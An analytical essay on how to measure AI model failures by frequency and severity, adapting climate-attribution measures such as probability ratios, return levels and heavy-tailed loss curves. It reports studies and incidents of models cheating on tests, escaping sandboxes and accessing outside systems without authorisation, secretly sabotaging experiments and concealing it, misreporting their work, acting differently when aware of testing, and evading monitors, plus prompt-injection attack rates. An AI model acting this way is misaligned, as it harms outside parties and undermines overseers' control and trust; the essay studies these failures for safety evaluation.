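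METR's scale is better for judging what a model is inclined to do, since luck and an alert reviewer don't lower the grade, while the OECD's is better for judging what AI has done to people. But the OECD's categories are not quite ranked by severity. A serious hazard that almost caused a disaster comes earlier in the list than a minor incident, though it may deserve more attention. Anyone who uses the scale for return levels has to decide on the order first.

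Small harms that add up are also hard to rate on a severity scale. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a reporting scheme with five severity levels on ten cases. One was a flood of nonconsensual deepfake images that peaked at about 6,700 an hour. They rated a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole series at level 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the series reached level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories.

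As with a heat wave, the analyst chooses what counts as one event. Counting each image separately gives a huge number of moderate events, while counting the whole series together gives one severe event.

Laws set their own event thresholds. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that a security breach could affect 10,000 users and cause documented psychological harm without reaching either number. A PR calculated at the legal threshold would not show any change in how often failures of this size occur.

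### What tiers allow and what they don't

METR's tiers are an ordinal scale. They put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. This is enough for a PR at any tier, and also for a return level, which is the tier that a model reaches once in N runs. Suppose that testers give two models the same 10,000 tasks and grade every run:

| Severity | Old model | New model | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
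| Tier 2 or higher | 100 runs | 300 runs | 3 |
| Tier 3 or higher | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10 |
| Tier 4 | 1 run | 5 runs | 5 |

The once-in-100-runs failure is tier 2 for the old model and tier 3 for the new one, which is a valid intensity attribution. But the once-in-1,000-runs failure is tier 3 for both, so the intensity hasn't changed at that return period, even though failures of tier 3 or higher are ten times as frequent with the new model. For temperature, a PR above 1 always goes with a positive ΔI. With only four tiers, however, the return level moves in jumps, and it can stay at the same tier despite a large change in frequency. It is therefore better to report the tier for several values of N, or the PR at every tier.

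Tiers on an ordinal scale can't be meaningfully subtracted from one another. It is fair to describe a change as "from tier 2 to tier 3", but "one tier worse" suggests that this step is as large as the step from tier 3 to tier 4, which nobody has established.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose one model fails twice at tier 2, and another fails once at tier 1 and once at tier 3. Both average 2. If the four tiers were numbered 1, 2, 10 and 100 instead, which preserves their order, the second model would average 5.5 and look much worse than the first.

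Anthropic averages scores of this kind in its automated audit, where one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge scores the behaviour on a scale up to 10. In the system card, lower numbers mean "a lower rate or severity" of the behaviour. An average can't separate rate from severity, because ten sessions scoring 4 points above the minimum raise it as much as five sessions scoring 8 points above. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, and they may be good enough for an overall ranking. But if it also published the share of sessions at or above each score, readers could calculate PR at any score and the score reached once in 100 or 1,000 sessions.

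Calculating ΔI as a difference requires real units. The OECD's form has an optional field for deaths, injuries, economic losses and the number of people affected. With these units, a developer could report that the loss that is exceeded once in a million runs has risen by $10,000. But failures without measurable harm, such as those in AISI's test, would all count as zero.

### Failures per what?

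A published failure rate depends on what the researchers divide by. Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, and found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to complete a user's task in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If each task takes 200 completions, and each completion independently has a 0.01% chance of containing such a workaround, about 2% of tasks will contain at least one.

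AISI counted the runs in which a model tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, where it has to find a hidden piece of text. Another language model monitored the runs for cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates range from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the same rates and 475 runs for each model. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

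These rates use a single, low threshold for cheating. A run in which a model looked up a solution on the internet counts the same as the most extreme run, in which a model tried to get into AISI's own systems from outside while working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible.

The highest failure rates come from tests that put a model in a situation where failure is likely. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies on Anthropic's research blog. They kept the scenarios that produced interesting failures and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment it is supposed to carry out. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

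| Behaviour | Rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 circumvents a restriction | Less than 0.01% | Monitored completion |
| Fable 5.1 reads files outside its test environment | One in thousands | Trial of one outside evaluation |
| Mythos 5.1 uses or looks for login details it shouldn't have | 0.43% | Training episode |
| Five models try to cheat | 7.8 to 14.1% | Cybersecurity test run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotages an experiment | 55% | Run of a scenario chosen for its failures |
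| Claude models try to guess login details | 100% | Run that stops at a login screen, with no details provided |

The third and last rows describe closely related behaviour. The rate is 0.43% in the third row and 100% in the last mainly because few training tasks give the model a reason to look for login details, while every run in the last row does.

Rates like the last two estimate a conditional probability, which in the notation used for weather patterns is the probability of E given C, where C is the situation the researchers set up. The rate in ordinary use is this probability multiplied by the probability of C, and nobody knows how often an agent in real use faces something like the sabotage scenario. If it happened once in a million runs, a 55% rate would mean about one case of sabotage in two million runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and tailored the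 scenarios to some of the models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made it fail.

Twenty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% range for 11 out of 20 is 34 to 74%, and a model that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues think 20 runs are enough to show that a model's behaviour recurs, but not to rank models.

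The choice of unit can change PR as well as the rate. Anthropic tested how well its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, a PR of 3.5. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 27 against Claude Opus 5, a PR of only 1.1. The unit can even change which model does better. In tests on a graphical desktop, Fable 5.1 did better per attempt (two successes out of 2,800, against five) but worse per scenario (two out of 14, against one), though Anthropic regards that last difference between the models as noise.

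Hours of use are another unit, and they matter more as agents work for longer. Suppose an old model fails once in 1,000 runs of ten minutes each, and a new one fails three times in 1,000 runs of two hours each. Per run, PR is 3. Per hour, PR is 0.25, because the old model fails once in 167 hours and the new one once in 667 hours. A user who wants to know how likely one delegated task is to go wrong needs the rate per run, while the rate per hour is more useful to someone who supervises agents around the clock.

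Some failures are hard to count in any unit. In its July test, AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 (8%) of 122 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from nine (21%) of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

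### Compared with which model?

Incident-reporting rules usually don't need a counterfactual, because they compare each event with a fixed definition. Gomez and colleagues argue that this approach fails for ongoing harms. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any harm would always be in force, while one triggered only by a single severe event might never apply. Gomez and colleagues instead recommend responding to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. They report that no AI framework works this way yet. Attribution also requires identifying what caused the change.

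The easiest counterfactual to use is an earlier model, much as climate scientists use the late 19th century in place of a world without emissions. In AISI's cheating tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs and its successor GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. The probability ratio is 0.81, with a 95% range of about 0.58 to 1.13 if the runs are independent. The newer model may cheat less, but 475 runs per model are too few to be sure.

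An earlier model usually differs from its replacement in more than one way, so comparing the two shows only the combined effect of the changes. The tests may also have changed. In the trial where Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment, a flaw in that environment made this possible. The outside tester then fixed the flaw. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 ran only after the fix, so nobody knows what it would have done with the flaw still there.

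Comparing two models on the same tasks is much fairer than comparing them on different mixes of tasks. Anthropic trained each model on a different mix, but it also reports how often models misreported their own work on the tasks they shared. On those tasks, the rate was 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, a PR of 0.31.

Safeguards complicate the comparison because users deal with a whole product, not just a model. When Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks risky, an older model may answer instead. In the coding test described above, the older model answered 95% of the requests, and all of the successful attacks were on it. The 9.26% figure is the right one for deciding whether to use the product, but it is nearly useless for measuring the effect of the new training.

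To learn the effect of a single training step, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details, and removed them from later training. An earlier model is a poor counterfactual here because every Claude model in the test guessed login details in 100% of runs, which gives a probability ratio (PR) of 1. Older models may have learned this from similar tasks. A rate of 100% also can't rise, so only a higher threshold could show that a new model is worse. Mythos 5.1 went on to commit more serious violations in about 20% of the runs, so a comparison at that level could still show a difference.

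Changing a permission or an instruction takes far fewer resources than training a second model. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds. The correct answer was always "no". In one version of the prompt, they added a sentence explaining that developers would use transcripts marked "no" to train future models not to refuse like this. With that sentence, Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 trials. The rate was 27.8% without the sentence and 16.7% when the consequences of the two answers were reversed.

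The experiment has two clean counterfactuals, because everything except the sentence about the consequence stayed the same. Compared with leaving the sentence out, PR is 3.1, which measures the effect of mentioning the consequence. Compared with reversing it, PR is 5.1, which measures the effect of which answer has the consequence. A wrong label has no degrees of severity, so the experiment can't produce a ΔI unless someone grades what the wrong label would do to later training.

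Several causes can each account for most of a failure, as warming and dry soil each did for the heat wave in Russia. Without internet access, the agents in AISI's July test could not have acted against anyone on the live internet, so the FAR of internet access is 1. If every Mythos 5 run had used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the rate for those runs might have fallen from 21% to about 3%, a FAR of 0.86, though the 3% comes from one run in 35. A third cause, according to AISI, was that some prompts misled agents into believing they could not solve the task within its scope.

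Permissions can also mediate a model's effect, as sea temperature mediated the effect of warming on European summers. A developer that trusts a new model more may give it more access, which may lead to worse failures. Testing both models with the same permissions is right for comparing their tendencies, but it excludes this effect. Estimating what the new model's release will change requires testing each model with the permissions it would have in practice.

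### From a small test to the worst of 100,000 queries

Even after these choices are made, a test rarely has enough runs to include the failures that matter most. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extrapolating the tail of the distribution, much as climate scientists do for rare heat waves.

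A language model's answers to the same query can vary. The model may refuse 999 times and give a dangerous answer once. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives each query a magnitude even if the behaviour never appears during the test.

For n queries, they define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is a return level, with n as the return period. To estimate it beyond the size of the test, they first convert each p into a score,

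ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They then assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, so the logarithm of the share S of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to S = 1/n. Converting the score back into a probability gives Q(n). The result is a simple rule, that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

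Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability Q of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has 1%. Then −log Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by two thirds. Extrapolating gives 3.07 for the one-in-10,000 query, or a probability of 4.6%, and 2.05 for the one-in-100,000 query. Although hardly any query in the test exceeded 1%, this implies that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour 13% of the time.

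The same curve gives what Jones and colleagues call "behaviour frequency", the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a fixed threshold. In this example, it is one in 100,000 for a threshold of 13%. They also calculate the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each is answered once. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially likely to produce it. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance.

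Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For dangerous information, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

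This is the closest published work to having both measures for AI, but it lacks the second curve needed to compare a factual world with a counterfactual one. Suppose that an older model reaches 13% only for one query in a million, and that each tenfold step has the same effect on it as on the new model. Its elicitation probability for one query in 100,000 is then 4.6%. PR is 10, and ΔI is about 8 percentage points.

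That ΔI would reflect a change in how reliably a query produces the behaviour, not a change in harm. The elicitation probability can rise while the dangerous answer stays exactly the same. Attributing severity in the ordinary sense would require grading the answers and fitting a tail to the grades, which works only if the grades have real units.

The forecasts are also only modestly precise for this purpose. For dangerous information, their estimates of behaviour frequency were wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 on average. If the errors for two models were unrelated, a PR of 10 could be mostly error. Testing both models on the same queries should cancel some of the error, but it can't fix Jones and colleagues' assumption that queries in real use resemble those in the test. People who want a dangerous answer will change their queries until they get one.

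## Judging AI failures that become rarer but worse

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model the company has released "by a significant margin", because it behaves as intended more consistently than earlier models on almost every measure. In the same paragraph, Anthropic writes that the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

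The first claim rests mainly on rates. In one simulated test, a model has to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask and a destructive shortcut available. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any other model in the test. It showed behaviour related to deception less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. When Anthropic's staff used the model in their own work, monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. Clear attempts to cover up a violation appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and only with earlier versions of the model.

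The second claim is that the remaining failures tend to be worse. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and found that the model's reckless actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, and its methods are often hard for an ordinary user to follow. People also give it wider permissions and check on it less because it usually does well.

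The two claims are compatible because the failure rate is only one of three factors in the expected harm:

expected harm = number of runs × failures per run × average harm per failure.

A new model that fails a third as often still causes more expected harm if the product of use and harm per failure more than triples. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview caused more incidents mainly because people used it more widely, and to a lesser extent because its early versions behaved slightly worse.

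Anthropic doesn't grade the incidents on a scale, so the evidence that failures have become worse is a few dozen cases and an argument about capability. One outside test in the system card comes closer to a graded comparison. The testers gave each model a transcript in which it seemed to have already begun undermining AI safety research, and counted how often it continued. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 3%, a probability ratio (PR) of 2.3. When Mythos Preview continued, its output didn't match its private reasoning 65% of the time, which suggests concealment, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

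If the 65% applies to the later version, Mythos Preview both continued the sabotage and concealed it in about 4.6% of cases, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.6. That is a PR of about 30, so the ratio is much larger for the worse behaviour, although the 0.15% probably comes from very few runs. Both ratios are conditional on the testers having supplied the beginning of the sabotage. Without that beginning, Mythos Preview never sabotaged the research.

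### Incidents and tests since April

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provided stronger evidence of severe failures. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

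Anthropic traces the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, faults it had already described in milder forms. It considers the four incidents more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of failure. They are therefore evidence of a change in intensity within a known class of failure, though four are too few to estimate a return level.

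The frequency of the four incidents depends almost entirely on the choice of exposure, the set of runs they are counted against. The incidents consist of seven runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so the rate is one run in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and counting only those makes the rate one in 1.3 million. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, which deliberately gave agents internet access, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the cyberattack safeguards on its general-release models were switched off in that test.

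Severe failures can also become rarer. Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, a probability ratio of roughly 0.4 at a high event threshold. However, the later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may be a poor guide to what they would do to real systems.

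*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding software flaws and less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it is supposed to work. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, a PR of 0.08 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This rate counts all failures above a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether those in the remaining 3.1% of scenarios were more or less serious than those in the 39%.

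Part of the fall could come from the model recognising that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 32 to 36% for other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour.

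If the same 43% applied in the sandbox test, and the model always behaved well when it was aware, its rate in the other scenarios would be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below 39%. But if it was aware in 95% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest could be as high as 62%. The fall is therefore good evidence of better behaviour only if awareness was not very common in that test.

Anthropic's overall risk rating has not fallen with the rates. In April, it considered the risk from misaligned models very low, though higher than before. In September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" in November, even though the sandbox rate had fallen more than 12-fold since Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but thinks such ratings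 ultimately depend on overall impressions rather than the data. Meanwhile, models are taking on larger jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that its engineers could not feasibly have done without the new model.

Falling failure rates may be only a small part of the argument that risk is low, as an outside review suggests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that the risk is low, but mainly because the models have limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They call the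 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If they are right that limited capability is what keeps the risk low, a lower failure rate may not keep it low once models become more capable.

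### Two models whose curves cross

An invented example shows how a model can fail less often and still be more dangerous. Model A fails in 1% of runs, and its successor, model B, fails in 0.1%. Every failure costs at least $100. The losses follow a Pareto distribution, a common choice for heavy-tailed quantities, so the share of failures that cost at least x dollars is (100/x)^α. A lower tail index, α, means a heavier tail. The index is 2 for model A and 1 for model B, perhaps because B has wider permissions.

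The chance per run of a loss of at least x dollars is then

p_A = 0.01 × (100/x)²,
p_B = 0.001 × (100/x).

Dividing the second by the first gives PR = x/1,000 for model B relative to model A:

| Loss of at least | Model A | Model B | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 runs | 1 in 1,000 runs | 0.1 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 runs | 1 in 10,000 runs | 1 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1 million runs | 1 in 100,000 runs | 10 |
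| $100,000 | 1 in 100 million runs | 1 in 1 million runs | 100 |

Model B is ten times less likely than model A to cause a loss of at least $100, but 100 times more likely to cause one of at least $100,000. Their exceedance curves cross at $1,000, so the new model looks better at thresholds below that and worse at thresholds above it. By contrast, when warming simply shifts a temperature distribution upwards, PR is above 1 at every threshold, and the choice of threshold affects only its size.

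The intensity change (ΔI) reverses in the same way:

| Loss reached once in | Model A | Model B | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | $316 | $100 | −$216 |
| 10,000 runs | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1 million runs | $10,000 | $100,000 | +$90,000 |
| 1 billion runs | $316,000 | $100 million | about +$99.7 million |

PR and ΔI still agree at any one point on the curves. But a developer may announce that failures have become ten times rarer, and a critic may reply that the worst failure in a million runs now does ten times as much damage. These claims seem to contradict each other, but both are right because they describe opposite ends of the curves.

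Neither measure gives the average loss. Model A's failures cost $200 on average, which comes to $2 per run. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1 has no finite average, so model B's average depends on the largest possible loss. If no failure can cost more than $1 million, model B costs about $1.02 per run, roughly half as much as model A. It costs more than model A only if a single failure can cost more than about $18 billion. A large company that can absorb any likely loss might therefore prefer model B, while a small firm that a $100,000 loss would bankrupt should prefer model A.

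### What a failure rate can and can't show

The practical argument for frequency is that testers can count failures without agreeing on how bad each one is. If they run each model 10,000 times, they can expect about 100 failures from model A and 10 from model B. With those counts, the 95% range for PR is roughly 0.05 to 0.19, so even this modest test clearly shows that model B fails less often. Others can repeat the test, and the developer can change the training and measure whether the rate falls.

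Frequency is also the right measure when a fixed line must not be crossed, as with a levee that either holds or fails. If a company has decided that no agent may leave its sandbox, the rates of 39% and 3.1% are the figures it needs. How far the agent went afterwards matters less, since the company has to respond to any escape.

The weakness is that a rate at a low threshold gives almost no information about the tail. In the same 10,000 runs, each model would cause about one loss of $1,000 or more, so the test would not show that model B's tail is heavier. Model B causes a loss of at least $100,000 only once in a million runs on average, so even a million runs would have a 63% chance of including one. Zero such failures in a million runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million.

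Anthropic tested the first usable version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving staff access to it as an agent, and found no reason to hold it back. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes many transcripts. They also tend to occur in very long sessions, which the automated tester had trouble imitating.

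### Why severity matters, and why it is hard to measure

The argument for judging failures by severity begins with how trivial most of them are. In the example, 99% of model A's failures and 90% of model B's cost less than $1,000, so the overall failure rate almost entirely measures small losses. Someone worried about catastrophe needs to know about the largest losses, where a change in the tail index matters far more than a tenfold change in the rate.

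People disagree about whether real catastrophic risk has this form. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) records a discussion about whether the greatest danger comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals or from systems that only very rarely do. RohanS is about 90% confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS thinks that even if this remained true of all future systems, their misbehavior on the few remaining inputs would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%.

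Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, disagrees. He thinks most of the risk comes from systems with consistently bad goals, and that rare misbehaviour matters mainly because it makes such systems more likely to arise. He accepts that rare failures raise the risk, but doubts that they more than double it. The dispute is partly about whether failures are independent. If a model goes wrong once in a million runs, for unrelated reasons each time, it has a tail like model B's. But a model with consistently bad goals that acts on them only when it expects to succeed could have the same failure rate in every test and then fail in many places at once. Neither a PR nor a return level calculated from tests would distinguish the two models.

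Even if failures are independent, severity is hard to estimate from so few cases. Suppose that testers record the ten failures that model B is likely to produce in 10,000 runs, and that a Pareto fit happens to give the correct tail index of 1. The 95% range for the index is then about 0.5 to 1.7. With an index of 0.5, a loss of at least $100,000 would occur about once in 30,000 runs, and with an index of 1.7, about once in 130 million. Ten failures are enough to show that model B fails less often than model A, but not how often it fails severely. The calculation also assumes that a Pareto distribution fits the largest losses, which no test of this size could check.

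The other difficulty is deciding how severe an incident is. METR's severity tiers are ordered, but someone still has to assign each incident to a tier, and that judgement can change. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the four incidents. Anthropic thought at the time that they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had often described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The incidents now counted as more serious alignment failures, although the models' actions were the same as before.

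People who agree on the facts of such incidents still disagree about what they mean. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the AI safety community has largely treated the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a crisis for alignment. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community and the cybersecurity community. The choice of severity scale can reflect this disagreement, since METR's scale grades the agent's conduct and the OECD's grades the harm.

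### How use and reporting distort the counts

Outside tests, researchers often have only a count of incidents that people noticed and reported. For *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such incidents. They define "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from the user's or developer's, but they also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring instructions.

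The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420 reports. A stronger model then scored each report from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained for the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 to 319.

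This is not a PR, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. The growth in a count is the product of three changes:

growth in incidents = growth in use × change in failure rate × change in reporting.

To estimate roughly how much reporting changed, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the incidents with the reports that passed the first filter, which grew by a factor of only 1.7. If reporting grew by the same factor, dividing the 4.9-fold growth in incidents by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9 for use and the failure rate combined. The failure rate would then have hardly changed if the use of agents tripled over those months, and would have fallen by about 70% if use grew tenfold.

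The 1.7 is an uncertain measure of reporting. More real incidents lead to more posts, so dividing by 1.7 may remove part of a real increase. But people may also have become better at documenting what they saw, which would raise the number of convincing reports without any change in the models. Several new models and a popular framework for running agents also came out during the period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these explanations, and that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing the total number of interactions in which it could have schemed.

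In the two-model example, suppose model B's low failure rate persuades people to use it ten times as much as model A. The total number of failures stays the same, but losses of at least $100,000 become 1,000 times as common, because each run is 100 times as likely to cause one and there are ten times as many runs. The total number of these large losses is what matters to the public, while a PR per run is better for finding out what the new model contributed.

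Most of the 698 incidents are near the lower limit for inclusion:

| Score out of 9 | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

The total therefore mainly reflects the lowest-scoring incidents, and a large change in those scoring 7 or more would barely affect it. The score also combines how bad the behaviour was with how convincing the evidence is, so a serious incident with a blurred screenshot could score lower than a minor one with a full transcript. Two expert reviewers scored 52 posts with an agreement of 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable but leaves room for dispute about individual cases, including the only one at the top of the scale.

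Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, but a few cases were moderately severe. The more severe harms were the hardest to classify, because an agent that destroys important data may have misunderstood its instructions rather than pursued a different goal. A count restricted to clear cases of scheming will therefore tend to omit the most harmful incidents.

Reporting can distort severity as well as frequency. Suppose that 1,000 mild and 10 severe incidents occur every year, and that people always report half of the severe ones. In the first year they also report 10% of the mild ones, but by the second year they have grown used to mild incidents and report only 2%. The reported incidents fall from 105 to 25, and the severe share rises from about 5% to 20%. Failures appear to have become rarer and worse, although only people's willingness to report mild incidents has changed.

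A company's own monitoring avoids some of these problems but has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If severe failures are more likely than mild ones to escape detection, monitoring will underestimate the rate of the failures that matter most.

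### When a mild failure is a warning

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that minor incidents are worth tracking, as near misses are in aviation. If agents ignore instructions more and more often, serious incidents may be becoming more likely, even if none have occurred yet.

How well mild failures warn of severe ones depends on whether the share of failures that become severe stays constant. If it does, twice as many mild failures mean twice as many severe ones, and mild failures are an excellent warning because they are much easier to count. In the two-model example, though, one in a million of model A's failures costs at least $100,000, compared with one in 1,000 of model B's. Someone who tracked only failures per run would see a 90% drop from A to B and miss that losses of this size had become 100 times as likely. A count of mild failures is therefore most useful while the model and its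 permissions stay the same, and it loses much of its value as a warning when either changes.

If severity is measured by the loss reached once in a million runs, one more $100 loss makes almost no difference. A mild failure matters if it stayed mild only because of luck or narrow permissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to do much more harm as agents gain access to financial systems and critical infrastructure. By this standard, an agent that evades a rule to delete an unimportant file is a more serious warning than one that makes an arithmetic mistake, even if the mistake did more damage.

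Anthropic's incidents partly support this view. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind them, so the mild cases were evidence of the kind of failure that followed, though not of how severe it would be. Anthropic admits that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Warning signs are also easy to find in hindsight. System cards list dozens of minor faults, and judging how well mild failures predict severe ones would require following all of them, including those that never led to anything worse.

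A developer can learn more from a mild failure by repeating it with higher stakes. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted models partway through its incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were more clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little as the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The same method would work for a failure that has done no harm yet. If a model stops breaking a rule once the consequences are serious, the developer can infer little about extreme failures from the mild one. If the model keeps breaking the rule, the mild failure deserves a high severity grade even though it did no harm.
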